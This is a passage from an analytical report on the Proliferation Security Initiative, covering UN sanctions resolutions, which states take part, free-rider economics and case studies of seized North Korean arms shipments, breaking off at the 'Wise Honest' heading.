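States have been slow to join the protocol, which took effect in July 2010. By March 2013 it had 33 parties with about 36% of the world's merchant tonnage, according to *A Tentative Assessment*. More than 20 of these were PSI participants, so most PSI participants had not joined. The United States had not joined either. Its Senate approved ratification in 2008, but the country did not ratify until 2015. A convention signed in Beijing in 2010 makes it a crime to carry such weapons on civil aircraft,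 but it created no procedure for intercepting the planes.

### What the Security Council added

The UN Security Council can impose obligations on every state under Chapter VII of the UN Charter and authorise force to back them up. It could let navies stop weapons shipments anywhere, but it has never done so.

Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, is the broadest measure. It requires every state to control weapons of mass destruction and related materials, police its borders, and regulate exports and transshipment. Unlike the PSI's Statement, it defines "related materials" as materials, equipment and technology that fall under relevant treaties and arrangements or appear on national control lists, and that could be used to make such weapons or their means of delivery. The definition is still broad, but precise enough for a customs lawyer to apply.

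China had kept the word "interdict" out of the resolution, which instead calls on states to "take cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking". The Congressional Research Service notes that the resolution gave no enforcement authority and did not mention the PSI. It helps interdiction indirectly, because a state that carries out its duties under the resolution will have a law its officials can apply when a suspect ship comes into port. It does not help a navy board a foreign ship on the high seas.

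The sanctions resolutions on North Korea and Iran go further. Over the years, the Security Council changed the wording of several inspection clauses from "calls upon", which makes a request, to "decides", which creates a legal duty.

| Resolution | On a state's territory, including its ports | On the high seas |
|---|---|---|
| 1874 (North Korea, 2009) | The Council asks states to inspect cargo if they have reasonable grounds for suspicion | It asks states to inspect suspect ships with the flag state's consent. A flag state that refuses must send the ship to a convenient port for inspection |
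| 1929 (Iran, 2010) | As in 1874 | States may ask the flag state for consent. If it refuses, it has no duty to send the ship to port |
| 2094 (North Korea, 2013) | States must inspect cargo if they have reasonable grounds for suspicion | If a ship refuses an inspection that its flag state has approved, states must keep it out of their ports, with a few exceptions |
| 2270 (North Korea, 2016) | States must inspect all cargo going to or coming from North Korea, with or without suspicion | No new boarding power |
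| 2375 (North Korea, September 2017) | No major change | As in 1874. If the flag state neither consents nor sends the ship to port, the sanctions committee may blacklist the ship, and the flag state must then deregister it |
| 2397 (North Korea, December 2017) | States must seize and inspect ships in port that they reasonably suspect of breaking the sanctions, and may do the same in their territorial waters | No new boarding power |

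Even the toughest of these resolutions still requires the flag state's consent to inspect a ship on the high seas. The Council instead added consequences for refusing. After 2009, a flag state that refused had to send the ship to port, and after 2017, one that neither consented nor sent the ship to port risked having to remove it from its register. That might matter to an open registry, which depends on fees and a good reputation, but it would not matter to North Korea as the flag state of its own ships.

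Security Council Resolutions 1874 and 1929 also require states to seize and dispose of banned goods found in these inspections. If a navy boarded a ship like the So San today with the flag state's consent and found North Korean missiles, it would have the authority to seize them, which the Americans lacked in 2002. But this authority covers only goods banned under the sanctions on North Korea and Iran, and it can lapse. Resolution 1929 was out of force for almost a decade under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, until the snapback procedure restored the old UN sanctions in September 2025.

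Russia and China resisted a general power of interdiction in 2004. In *The Proliferation Security Initiative as a New Paradigm for Peace and Security*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Shulman (2006) expected that the Security Council would not use its Chapter VII powers for the PSI's purposes as long as China was opposed. In 2009 China voted for resolution 1874, and later for the other five resolutions in the table. It was evidently willing to accept inspections when the Council chose the target and China could veto the choice.

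### Does the PSI erode freedom of navigation?

China, India and Pakistan have raised legal objections to the PSI. Durkalec reports that they fear participants would interfere with innocent passage and infringe their sovereignty. They also object to interceptions on the high seas, worry about the status of warships and military aircraft, and ask who decides which states are "of proliferation concern". All three nevertheless joined the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a voluntary arrangement that the United States and Russia led jointly.

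The usual reply is that the PSI gives nobody any new powers, so it cannot take away anyone's rights. Heintschel von Heinegg (2006) gives this some support in *The Proliferation Security Initiative: Security vs. Freedom of Navigation?*, writing that the founders seemed ready for a more aggressive approach at their Brisbane meeting in July 2003 but chose a far more cautious one in Paris that September. Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, endorsed the initiative, and a high-level panel he had appointed urged all states to join.

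This is a good answer for the high seas, where the Statement asks states to board only their own ships and to consider requests from others. It is less convincing closer to shore. A Chinese freighter passing 20 miles off the coast of a PSI state on its way to Iran has a strong claim to be left alone, but the Statement commits that state to stop or search it if suspicion is reasonable. What the state does then depends on how it reads the general condition about international law. As of 2012 the participants had never published a common reading. Durkalec sees some advantages in this ambiguity, since states with different legal views can all endorse the PSI and traffickers cannot be sure what will happen. A suspicious outsider would object to the same ambiguity.

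Shulman agrees with the critics that the PSI might change the law, and he supports it for that reason. He hopes it will make force "a more ordinary tool" of international security and let states use it in small amounts without starting a war, which would not reassure Indian or Chinese officials.

Shulman also thinks the European Union was uneasy about American intentions. When it endorsed the PSI in 2004, it promised to support interdiction only as far as national, European and international law allowed, and he takes this as a blunt message to Washington about respecting the law. He seems to read too much into the condition, since the PSI's own Statement contains almost the same one, and the United States had agreed to that Statement nine months earlier.

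The United States has weakened its case for the PSI by not joining the Law of the Sea Convention. Admiral Patrick Walsh, then the US Navy's second most senior officer, told a Senate committee in 2008 that staying out was holding back efforts to expand the PSI. It is hard to promise other countries that the initiative will respect a treaty its leader will not join. American opponents have argued that joining would limit US sovereignty, and the Senate has not approved the convention.

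### Self-defence and other ways to stretch the law

Some lawyers and officials have looked for a right to board without anyone's consent. According to Shulman, Bolton at first defended the PSI as collective self-defence, the right of states to help one another against an attack. No other core member endorsed this argument, and he dropped it.

Governments had good reason not to justify interdiction as self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but centrifuge parts are years away from producing a bomb, which the buyer may never use. If self-defence covered a risk this distant, any state could use it to stop its rivals' arms imports. The United States would have much to lose because it ships a lot of weapons by sea.

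Heintschel von Heinegg has proposed a narrower version. According to *A Tentative Assessment*, he argues that a state could justify a boarding as self-defence or as a countermeasure if the shipment has a terrorist background. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful step taken in response to another state's breach of its obligations. This argument is more plausible for a warhead on its way to a group that has already carried out attacks. It would not help with most of the trade the PSI was set up to stop, in which governments buy parts through front companies.

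A state might also plead necessity. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 rules on state responsibility, this defence may excuse an unlawful act that was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, though the state may still have to pay compensation. It might be the most honest defence in an extreme case, such as when a ship is carrying a live nuclear weapon and its flag state refuses to respond. A government that relied on it would be admitting that the boarding broke the ordinary rules, so it could hardly use the defence routinely.

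The slowest route is customary law, which can change if enough states act in a new way and accept it as law. Some scholars cited in *A Tentative Assessment* think that the PSI may gradually create a new exception to freedom of navigation. But as long as PSI states insist that they are acting under the existing rules, and board ships only with consent, their conduct is evidence for those rules. Michael Byers, a Canadian legal scholar, suggests that boarding agreements could produce a new customary rule if enough countries signed them, but 11 agreements with one navy are far too few.

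Shulman compares the PSI to Britain's campaign against the transatlantic slave trade, in which the Royal Navy captured slave ships and a moral cause eventually became a universal rule. The comparison is partly sound, but the campaign also relied on treaties in which other countries agreed to let the British search their ships. Lawyers now cite those treaties as a precedent for the PSI's boarding agreements. Even today, Article 110 lets a warship board a foreign ship suspected of slave trading, but not seize it.

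## Which states take part and how unevenly they contribute

Flag states and port states hold most of the legal power to stop a shipment, so the PSI can achieve only what they are willing to do. Well over half the world's countries, 116 in all, have endorsed its principles, but a much smaller group plans the exercises, hosts the meetings and signs statements about particular countries. Several states with very useful ports or ship registers are not in that smaller group.

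### From 11 states to 116

The PSI grew fastest at the start. By Durkalec's count, around 60 states supported it in March 2004, 91 in May 2008 and 98 in September 2010. Almost half of the 98 were European. Over the next 13 years the total rose by only eight, to 106. (Some sources give 105 for the later part of this period. The Congressional Research Service counted 105 countries plus the Holy See in 2018, which probably explains the difference.)

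Growth picked up again in 2024, mostly because the United States sought endorsements in Africa. *PSI Celebrates 20 Years* (Davenport, 2023) reports that Bonnie Jenkins, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, had called the continent "underrepresented". According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, the United States and Morocco held a meeting in Marrakesh early in 2024 with 22 African countries that had not yet endorsed the initiative, and five endorsed it there. More followed over the summer. Guinea-Bissau became the 114th endorsing state in August, according to the Panafrican News Agency's *Guinea-Bissau endorses Proliferation Security Initiative* (2024), and the U.S. Department of State's *Tonga Endorses the Proliferation Security Initiative* lists Tonga as the 115th. The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List*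 (2024), dated 19 November, has 116 names, 15 of them African. The participants in Pacific Shield gave the same total in their *APER Joint Statement* in December 2025.

Russia is missing from the 2024 list. It appears to be the only state that has dropped out, since every other state in Durkalec's total for 2010 is still listed, including Russia's ally Belarus. The list gives no date or reason.

Some of the states still on the list are surprising. Yemen, which bought the missiles on the So San, has endorsed the PSI, and so has Libya, which ordered the centrifuges on the BBC China. Afghanistan endorsed it before the Taliban returned to power. Durkalec mentions the hope that bringing in countries with doubtful records might improve their behaviour, but a state can endorse the principles without changing its behaviour.

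### Who stays out

The most important states that have not joined are China, India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa and Egypt. Around 2010, six of the world's ten busiest ports were in China. Egypt controls the Suez Canal, and Indonesia lies along the Strait of Malacca. The Arms Control Association says that China and Pakistan have supplied technology to other countries' weapons or missile programmes in the past, which makes them likely origins of suspect shipments.

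In early 2004, the Arms Control Association reported that China and Russia both questioned whether intercepting cargo in transit was legal or practical, and that Bolton had returned from Moscow without an agreement. Russia joined four months after his trip, on 31 May 2004, at the PSI's first-anniversary meeting in Krakow. Its reasons are unclear, but it received a place in the core group that steered the initiative, and Durkalec writes that the steering states saw such invitations as a way to attract important countries.

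China announced in September 2005 that it would not take part, citing concerns about legality. India and Pakistan have raised similar objections, mainly about innocent passage and sovereignty.

In March 2006, Indonesia turned down a direct request from US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice to join the PSI. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Indonesia said the PSI contravened the Law of the Sea Convention. Three months later, its defence minister said the government was considering taking part case by case, but Indonesia has still not endorsed the PSI's principles. Durkalec attributes this reluctance to concern about Indonesia's sovereignty in the Strait of Malacca.

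Durkalec lists Brazil and South Africa among the important absentees but reports no objection specific to either. They may share two general complaints he describes: that the United States dominates the PSI and that taking part could slow trade.

Malaysia had the same worry about the strait as Indonesia, and the factory that made Libya's centrifuge parts had been there. In 2009 it sent observers to Singapore's second Deep Sabre exercise, as did India and Pakistan. On 29 April 2014 it became the 103rd state to endorse the PSI. Endorsing did not require Malaysia to give up any control over the strait, because under the Statement a state need act only as far as its own law allows. The same would be true for Indonesia, which suggests its objection is at least partly political.

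South Korea also stayed out at first, but reportedly because it feared antagonising North Korea, which warned that it would treat South Korean participation as an "act of war". South Korea endorsed the PSI anyway on 26 May 2009, the day after a North Korean nuclear test. It later joined the Operational Experts Group and hosted the PSI's 20th-anniversary meeting on Jeju Island.

Durkalec lists Taiwan among the large Asian ship registries outside the PSI, and it is not on the 2024 list. Endorsement is open to states, and most governments do not recognise Taiwan as one. Admitting it would also end any remaining chance of bringing in China. Taiwan could still apply the principles under its own law and respond privately to US requests. Taiwan's absence has been a minor problem for controlling missile parts, but it would be a serious one for controlling advanced chips, since Taiwan makes most of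 them.

### Who does the work

The Operational Experts Group took over steering the PSI from its founders. The founders had enlarged their core group to 15 states in 2004 by adding Canada, Norway, Russia and Singapore, but other participants objected that it created two classes of state. The founders replaced it with political meetings open to every supporter, while the experts continued to plan exercises and handle legal, intelligence and enforcement questions. Argentina, Denmark, Greece, New Zealand, South Korea and Turkey brought the expert group to 21 states.

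According to Durkalec, the group's members are chosen for their political weight, commitment, importance to shipping and region. The membership is still lopsided, with ten of the 21 members belonging to the European Union in 2012. The Arms Control Association points out that Argentina is the only South American member and that there are no African members. Of the countries with the five largest ship registries in 2010, only Greece had a seat. The other four were Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and the Bahamas. Among the main transshipment hubs, Singapore and the South Korean port of Busan are in member countries, but Dubai is not.

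In 2008 the European Union itself asked for observer status, arguing that it writes customs and dual-use export rules that apply directly in all its member states. The United States was sceptical. Opponents said that interdiction decisions are national, that EU members already made up half of the expert group, and that other organisations would then ask for seats too. As of 2012, EU delegations had taken part in their own right only in the experts' regional meetings.

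Within the expert group, the United States has hosted the most exercises. The Arms Control Association calculates that it hosted 11 of the 40 held in the PSI's first six years. Durkalec counts 17 of 49 by March 2012, including four hosted jointly with Panama and two with the United Arab Emirates. Australia and France follow with four each. If the two counts use the same definition, the United States hosted six of the nine exercises between 2009 and early 2012, so its share was growing as the number of endorsing states levelled off.

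Other countries also lost enthusiasm for meetings. The expert group met three to five times a year until 2009, when it began meeting only once a year. Durkalec thinks one cause may have been that members were reluctant to host. The group has no formal chair, so the United States or another member usually approached a country that had not hosted for a while. In May 2009 the United States also became the "Focal Point", which passes information between all the endorsing states. It hoped that another member of the expert group would eventually take over, but Durkalec was unsure whether anyone wanted to.

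Attendance at the big political meetings has fallen too. In 2008, when the PSI had 91 endorsing states, 88 states attended the fifth-anniversary meeting in Washington. In May 2023, when it had 106, the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 71 states at the Jeju meeting. By the end of that meeting, 58 states had endorsed its joint statement, and the published text lists 66 (Proliferation Security Initiative, 2023). The statement is general and contains no new commitments, but 40 of the PSI's endorsing states are not listed.

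The Asia-Pacific is an exception to most of this. Since 2014, Australia, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States have taken turns hosting an exercise every year or nearly every year. With New Zealand's exercise in November 2026, each has hosted twice, so the United States does one-sixth of the hosting. Jenkins urged the PSI to copy the arrangement in other regions. It probably works because the group is small enough for everyone to notice if a country skips its turn.

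### Two statements on Iran

A statement about Iran is a better test of a government's political commitment than hosting an exercise, because only the statement requires the government to name an opponent.

On 18 October 2023, the day UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme were due to expire, 47 states that had endorsed the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) promised to keep stopping missile and drone parts from reaching or leaving Iran. They did so in the PSI's *Joint Statement on UN Security Council Resolution 2231 Transition Day* (2023). The signatories made up 44% of the PSI's endorsing states, and 32 of them were European. Bahrain was the only Gulf state to sign, Morocco was the only African one, and no Southeast Asian state signed.

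Eighteen of the 21 states in the expert group signed, and Russia, Singapore and Turkey did not. The table, which uses registry rankings from 2010, shows larger gaps among the registries and hubs.

| State | Why it matters for interdiction | Jeju statement, May 2023 | Iran statement, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | Largest ship registry | Yes | Yes |
| Greece | Fourth-largest registry; expert group | Yes | Yes |
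| South Korea | Busan; expert group | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Transshipment hub; expert group | Yes | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Dubai, a transshipment hub | Yes | No |
| Turkey | Land border with Iran; expert group | Yes | No |
| Malta | Open registry that Iran has used heavily | Yes | No |
| Liberia | Second-largest registry | No | No |
| Marshall Islands | Third-largest registry | No | No |
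| Bahamas | Fifth-largest registry | No | No |
| Malaysia | Ports on the Strait of Malacca | No | No |
| Russia | Expert group | No | No |

Singapore, Turkey, the UAE and Malta supported the PSI in general in May but did not sign the October text on Iran. Malta was the only EU country that did not sign. A UN panel found that at the start of 2010, almost 94% of Iranian-controlled tonnage was registered abroad, more than 70% of it in Malta.

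Even so, 47 was a good turnout by the PSI's standards. In January 2018, only 17 endorsing states joined a statement supporting two new Security Council resolutions on North Korea, though every UN member was already obliged to carry out those resolutions.

The next Iran statement came out on 2 October 2026, a year after the snapback of UN sanctions. It had 56 signatories, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026). They pledged to block direct and indirect transfers through their territory, exchange information quickly, review their laws where necessary and support interdictions. Press reports named a few of the signatories, including Greece and Cyprus (Garantzioti, 2026, for the Cyprus News Agency) and Lithuania (Daily Baltic, 2026). It is unclear whether Singapore, Turkey or the UAE signed.

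The number of signatories rose from 47 to 56, but the PSI itself had grown by ten states, so the share that signed rose only from 44% to 48%. The two promises also differed. In 2023 the UN restrictions were ending, so the signatories offered to do more than the Security Council would require. In 2026 the old resolutions were back in force, and much of the text repeated duties that states already had, which should have made signing easier. But The Jerusalem Post's *US, partners tighten efforts to block weapons transfers to Iran* reports that the 2026 statement also supported an American sanctions campaign, while the United States was at war with Iran. This may have put off governments that had no objection to the rest.

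### What a signature shows

A government that signs a statement like this is willing to oppose Iranian procurement publicly, but its customs officers may lack the legal power to seize missile parts, or may not look for them. Belize and Palau signed in 2023, though neither has a port comparable to Singapore's.

A missing signature is also weak evidence that a state won't cooperate. Singapore has hosted four large PSI exercises, and the UAE has hosted at least two with the United States. A government may decline to sign a public text because it trades with Iran or fears retaliation, and still act quietly on a tip. Others may have missed the deadline.

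Liberia, the Marshall Islands and the Bahamas have binding ship-boarding agreements with the United States, which are more valuable than a signature on a statement. Only five of the eleven countries with such agreements signed the 2023 statement, but the agreements still bind the other six.

States outside the PSI sometimes help as well. An American official said in 2004 that the United States had been working with China on some interdictions for several years. In August 2008, India reportedly refused to let a North Korean plane bound for Iran cross its airspace, after a request from Washington. Durkalec concludes that whether a country participates in the PSI does not necessarily reflect what it does in practice.

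The participation figures are a fairly good measure of diplomatic support but a poor measure of effort. A better measure of effort would be how often each state received a request and how it responded, but governments keep that information secret.

### Why states leave the work to others

Economists' standard explanation for this pattern comes from *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), in which Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser asked why the United States paid so much of the cost of NATO. They started from the idea that deterrence protects all the allies, even if only one pays for it, and that nobody can exclude the others. Free-riding means enjoying such a benefit while leaving the costs to others.

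Suppose that each ally decides for itself how much defence to buy. It compares the cost of one more unit, *C*, with the value of that unit to itself, *V*, and stops buying when the two are equal. But the unit also benefits everybody else. For the alliance as a whole, the right place to stop is where the cost equals the combined value to all the members:

*V*₁ + *V*₂ + … + *V*ₙ = *C*

Each ally counts only its own *V*, so together they buy too little defence. They also contribute unevenly. A large country has more to protect and would pay for a good deal of defence even if it were alone, and once it has, a small ally gains little from adding more. Olson and Zeckhauser found that the larger economies in NATO tended to spend a bigger share of their income on defence.

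This fits the PSI quite well. Stopping a centrifuge from reaching Iran makes many countries safer, including those that did nothing to stop it. The United States has the most at stake, so it ran the exercises and became the Focal Point while others turned down invitations to host.

The temptation can be strong enough to prevent a seizure that would benefit the group. Suppose that seizing a shipment is worth 100 in total to a hundred states, or 1 to each. The ship is in one state's port, and that state would lose 5 by unloading it, storing the cargo, dealing with the owner's lawyers and angering the buyer. The seizure would leave the group 95 better off overall but the port state 4 worse off, so the port state lets the ship go.

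Now suppose that the United States alone values the seizure at 30, and the other 99 states share the remaining 70. The United States would willingly pay the whole cost of 5, but it cannot open a container in another country's port. It has to persuade the port state, whose share of the benefit is now about 0.7, so a payment of a little over 4 would be enough. Threatening a penalty of the same size would also work. The payment could be cash, training, intelligence or goodwill, and much American diplomacy around the PSI can be seen as this kind of bargain.

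The hundred states could also agree that each will always seize suspect cargo in its own port. Over 100 shipments, each state would gain 100. If the shipments were spread evenly, each state would handle one and lose 5 by it, for a net gain of 95. But traffickers use the same few hubs. A port state that handled 20 of the shipments would break even, and one that handled 30 would have a net loss of 50. The agreement therefore suits nearly every state except those it depends on most. This may partly explain why small European countries with no major ports sign PSI statements so readily.

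The example leaves out the private benefits of taking part. Endorsing the PSI places almost no burden on a state and brings it training, contacts and good relations with Washington, whether or not it ever stops a ship. That would explain why so many states have endorsed the principles and attended exercises, while far fewer will take a public position on a particular target.

### When one weak port spoils the effort

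Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that contributions add up, so a large effort by one ally makes up for a small effort by another. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that some common efforts work differently. He imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds a section of the sea wall. Water comes in at the lowest section, so everyone's protection depends on the smallest contribution. He called this the weakest-link case. In the opposite case, best shot, only the largest contribution counts.

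One competent state is enough to interdict a shipment on a given route. Malaysia and Dubai did not stop Khan's centrifuge parts, but Germany and Italy did. When traffickers can choose between routes, however, the overall catch rate depends on the route where they are least likely to be caught. Suppose a trafficker has a 60% chance of being caught on one route and a 20% chance on another. If he knows this, he will use the second. Raising the first figure to 90% would catch no more shipments, while raising the second to 40% would double the number caught.

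Free-riding largely disappears in Hirshleifer's weakest-link case, provided that everyone suffers from the weakest contribution. An islander who leaves a gap in the wall floods his own house, so he has a good reason to build as high as his neighbours. But a port that lets missile parts through may be a long way from where the missiles will land, and it earns money from the traffic. Its temptation to leave the work to others is as strong as in Olson and Zeckhauser's model, and the damage to the common effort is greater.

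Another exercise in a country that already has good controls therefore adds little, unless traffickers use it as a route. The money would be better spent on the weakest port. However, traffickers do not always know which port is weakest, and changing routes takes time and money, so stronger controls elsewhere still do some good.

### The case for broad, shallow participation

The PSI's supporters can reasonably answer the charge that most endorsing states do very little by pointing out that nobody knows in advance where the next shipment will go. A country that has done nothing for ten years may have the only suitable port, and it helps if its government has already accepted the principles and named an official to call. This readiness requires little of most states, and asking a landlocked country to hold naval exercises would be wasteful.

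Hirshleifer's weakest-link case is also a reason to want wide coverage, since each country that joins potentially closes a gap. In 2010 the PSI included 26 of the 35 largest ship registries, with about 80% of the world's tonnage. Two of the missing registries, Malaysia and Vietnam, have since joined. Durkalec adds that a large number of endorsements can help establish an international norm against this trade.

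These arguments are strongest for countries where endorsement leads to further action. In March 2004 the PSI's core participants said they expected a new partner to review its laws, name a contact point, take part in exercises and operations when it can, and consider a ship-boarding agreement. A state that has done these things is much more useful than one that has only announced its support. But nobody checks whether states have taken these steps, and if a country has endorsed the principles but has no law against the goods, traffickers can keep using its ports.

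Durkalec notes that enlarging the old core group seemed likely to make decisions harder. The PSI has avoided that problem by planning in a small group and asking very little of everyone else. This division of labour is sensible as long as the small group includes the countries with the most important ports and registries, but it currently includes only some of them.

### Paying the states that act

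The PSI has no common budget, so each country pays for what it does. The Arms Control Association notes that even in the United States the initiative has had no dedicated funding. The association recommends that governments set money aside to keep activities going and to reimburse states that detain ships, so that cooperation does not become too expensive for them.

Reimbursement directly addresses the problem in the worked example. If the port state recovers its 5, seizing the cargo leaves it 1 better off. Split among the other 99 states, the bill would be about 0.05 each. Some of them would still try to avoid paying, because states can free-ride on a fund too. But collecting a known sum from a government is easier than finding out whether its customs officers are trying hard enough.

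A fund that paid only for successful seizures would leave the port state to pay when a tip was wrong. It would be better to cover the cost of any search made in good faith at another state's request, including any claim by the owner for compensation. The country that sent the tip could pay a larger share, which would discourage careless requests.

So far, the United States has mostly offered help in kind. Iran Watch's *Implementation of Iran-Related United Nations Security Council Resolutions* describes a January 2026 symposium in Prague at which the United States sought commitments on the restored UN sanctions from several countries that intended to receive American technical assistance. This is close to the bargain in the example. However, training and equipment help a state carry out a search but don't compensate it for what it may lose by doing so.

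The Arms Control Association also suggests making seats in the expert group conditional on ratifying the SUA Convention's 2005 protocol, and giving more seats to other regions. Some governments want a seat, so the condition could be an easy way to get them to contribute more. But the two ideas could conflict, because strict entry conditions might keep out the African and Asian countries that the group needs.

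Money and status will not persuade every state to take part. A fund can pay for cranes, storage and lawyers, but the UAE also has to consider Iran, which lies across the Gulf, and South Korea had to weigh a threat of war before it endorsed the PSI. These risks are hard to value in money, and a state that faces them will probably want protection more than reimbursement.

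## The record against North Korean procurement and arms exports

North Korea supplied the missiles on the So San. The public record of its later shipments is unusually full, and most of it comes from the United Nations. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the Security Council banned trade with it in heavy weapons and in nuclear and missile goods. In 2009 the Council extended the ban to all North Korean arms exports and set up a Panel of Experts, with seven members and later eight, to investigate breaches. Governments that seized a shipment had to report it to the Council's sanctions committee, and the Panel could then examine the goods and trace the companies behind them.

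The Panel's reports are the best evidence available, but they are incomplete. Some governments reported seizures late, and the UN Panel of Experts (2010) wrote that it could not determine how many other arms shipments had gone undetected. The table covers six of the best-known cases.

| Case | Who acted, and on what legal ground | What they found | The PSI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang Nam 1, June 2009 | South-East Asian governments, which can close their ports to a ship | Nothing, because nobody searched it | None visible |
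| Aircraft in Bangkok, December 2009 | Thailand, on its own territory, under UN sanctions | 35 tons of arms | None visible; Thailand had not yet endorsed it |
| MV Light, May 2011 | The US Navy, with the flag state's consent | Nothing, because the crew refused a search | A PSI boarding agreement with Belize |
| Chong Chon Gang, July 2013 | Panama, at its canal, under its own law and UN sanctions | Two fighter jets, missile-system parts and ammunition | Indirect at most; Panama had endorsed it |
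| Jie Shun, August 2016 | Egypt, in its territorial waters, under UN sanctions | Parts for about 29,000 rocket-propelled grenades | None visible; Egypt has not endorsed it |
| Wise Honest, 2018 to 2019 | Indonesia, under its maritime law, then a US court, under American sanctions law | A cargo of coal | None visible; Indonesia has not endorsed it |

### Kang Nam 1 and the move to other people's ships

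The Kang Nam 1 sailed for Myanmar in June 2009, shortly after the Security Council adopted resolution 1874. Because it flew the North Korean flag, other states could not in practice search it on the high seas. But the resolution required states to refuse fuel and other services to a North Korean ship if they had reasonable grounds to suspect its cargo. Countries in South-East Asia would not let the ship into their ports, and it turned back to North Korea. No government has shown what it was carrying.

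Until then, North Korea had often used its own ships for this trade. Five months earlier, one of them had delivered weapons to the Democratic Republic of Congo. After the Kang Nam 1 incident, the UN Panel of Experts found that North Korea relied more on foreign container ships. Exporters sealed mislabelled crates at the port of Nampo and sent them abroad, where freight forwarders packed them into standard containers with other goods and wrote new shipping documents. The forwarders usually did not know what was in the crates.

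By February 2010, customs officers in three countries had caught such cargoes anyway. The United Arab Emirates took a military shipment for Iran off the ANL Australia, where it had been declared as parts for an oil-boring machine. South Korea found four containers of chemical-protection clothing for Syria in Busan. South African officials in Durban found tank parts for the Republic of Congo, declared as "spare parts of bulldozer", in containers lined with sacks of rice. Ships under the flags of the Bahamas, Panama, Britain and Liberia had carried these goods, but officials searched the cargo in port, so the flags did not matter. Of the three countries, only South Africa had not endorsed the PSI.

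### The aircraft in Bangkok

On 11 December 2009 an Ilyushin-76 cargo plane from Pyongyang landed in Bangkok to refuel. According to IPIS (2010), a Belgian research institute, the Thai authorities acted on American intelligence and together with Ukraine's security service. The air waybill described 145 crates of "mechanical parts", but the crates contained rockets, rocket-propelled grenades and shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles.

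The flight plan listed a Ukrainian airport as the destination, but the UN Panel found that the consignee was in Iran. A company in the UAE owned the plane, which was registered in Georgia. A shell company in New Zealand had leased it and chartered it to another shell company in Hong Kong.

The cargo was reportedly worth $18 million. Experts told the Panel that North Korea probably earned $100 million or more a year from arms and missiles, so this flight may have carried up to 18% of a year's sales.

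Thailand did not endorse the PSI until November 2012, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. It could still seize the arms in 2009 because it had a tip, the plane was on a Thai runway and a Security Council resolution required the seizure. The operation depended on the plane needing fuel. The Panel pointed out that some modern cargo aircraft could fly from North Korea to Iran without stopping, if neighbouring countries let them through, and that resolution 1874 provided no way to inspect them.

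### MV Light

The clearest test of the PSI's own procedures came on 26 May 2011, when the destroyer USS McCampbell caught up with the MV Light south of Shanghai. American officials suspected the Light of carrying missile technology to Myanmar. The ship had a North Korean owner and crew but flew the flag of Belize, which had a boarding agreement. Belize quickly consented to a boarding, according to RSIS (2011), a school of international studies in Singapore.

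The Americans then asked four times to come aboard, and the crew refused each time. North Korea said the ship was taking industrial chemicals to Bangladesh, according to a White House official cited in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Navy Turns Back North Korean Ship*. The destroyer's crew did not board by force. According to DVB, a Burmese news outlet citing the New York Times, this was because the United States feared starting a war in Korea and would have been embarrassed if the cargo had proved legal.

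The Light turned back under this pressure. If it was carrying missile parts, Myanmar did not get them on that voyage, but North Korea kept them. The boarding agreement solved the legal problem in a few hours, but the Americans still had to decide whether to send armed sailors onto a ship full of hostile North Koreans without being sure what was in the hold.

### Chong Chon Gang

Panama was able to stop the Chong Chon Gang because the ship had to pass through its canal. Officials stopped it on the Atlantic side in July 2013, reportedly while looking for drugs. The UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2014) describes 25 containers and six trailers under more than 200,000 bags of Cuban sugar. They held two dismantled MiG-21 fighters, 15 MiG-21 engines, parts of surface-to-air missile systems, and ammunition. It was the largest seizure of arms going to or from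 North Korea since the sanctions began.

Cuba said it was sending the weapons to be repaired and returned. It argued that this was not a "transfer", since it still owned them, and that the resolution's ban on "maintenance" did not cover "repair". The Panel accepted neither argument. If a transfer required a change of ownership, any country could lend or lease weapons to North Korea.

The investigators also obtained the ship's papers, which showed that the operators had planned the voyage carefully. The captain had secret instructions, with code words and a false declaration to use at the canal. Around Cuba, the crew switched off the automatic identification system, which broadcasts a ship's position. The captain left Mariel, where the crew had loaded the arms, off his list of ports. The crew had also stowed the containers deep in the hold under the sugar, although dangerous cargo is safer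 on top.

Ocean Maritime Management, a North Korean company, ran the voyage from Pyongyang and Vladivostok. It paid the costs through a Singapore firm that shared an address with the North Korean embassy there. The Security Council sanctioned the company a year later, as Marine Link's *UN Places Sanctions against North Korean Shippers* (2014) reported. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called Panama's action the biggest success of the UN sanctions so far, and noted that the North Korean general who had negotiated the deal in Havana seemed to have lost his job.

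Panama took part in PANAMAX, an annual exercise that included a PSI scenario in 2009. Panama did not need the PSI to search a ship in its own waters, but the practice may have helped.

### Jie Shun

The Jie Shun left the North Korean port of Haeju in July 2016 under a Cambodian flag, with a North Korean captain. The United States warned Egypt through diplomatic channels, and customs agents were waiting when the ship entered Egyptian waters south of the Suez Canal, according to The Times of Israel's *Egypt secretly ordered more than 30,000 grenades from North Korea*.

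Inspectors found 24,384 disassembled rocket-propelled grenades, and materials for another 4,616, beneath about 2,300 tonnes of iron ore. The UN Panel of Experts (2017) calls this the largest ammunition seizure under the sanctions on North Korea. The shipping papers described the crates as parts for an underwater pump, and the shipper's address was a hotel in the Chinese port of Dalian. The Security Council had by then also restricted trade in North Korean iron ore, so the ore shipment violated the sanctions too.

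Canvas patches nailed to the crates covered the buyer's name, but NK News' *Seized N. Korean ammunition was headed to Egyptian ballistic missile producer* reports that the Panel later identified the destination as a weapons factory in Cairo. Egypt had therefore intercepted, at Washington's request, a cargo bound for an Egyptian arms maker. Its army blew up part of the ammunition that November while UN experts watched. Once the Americans had described the ship to Egyptian officials, letting it through would have been very awkward, whoever had placed the order.

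### Wise Honest

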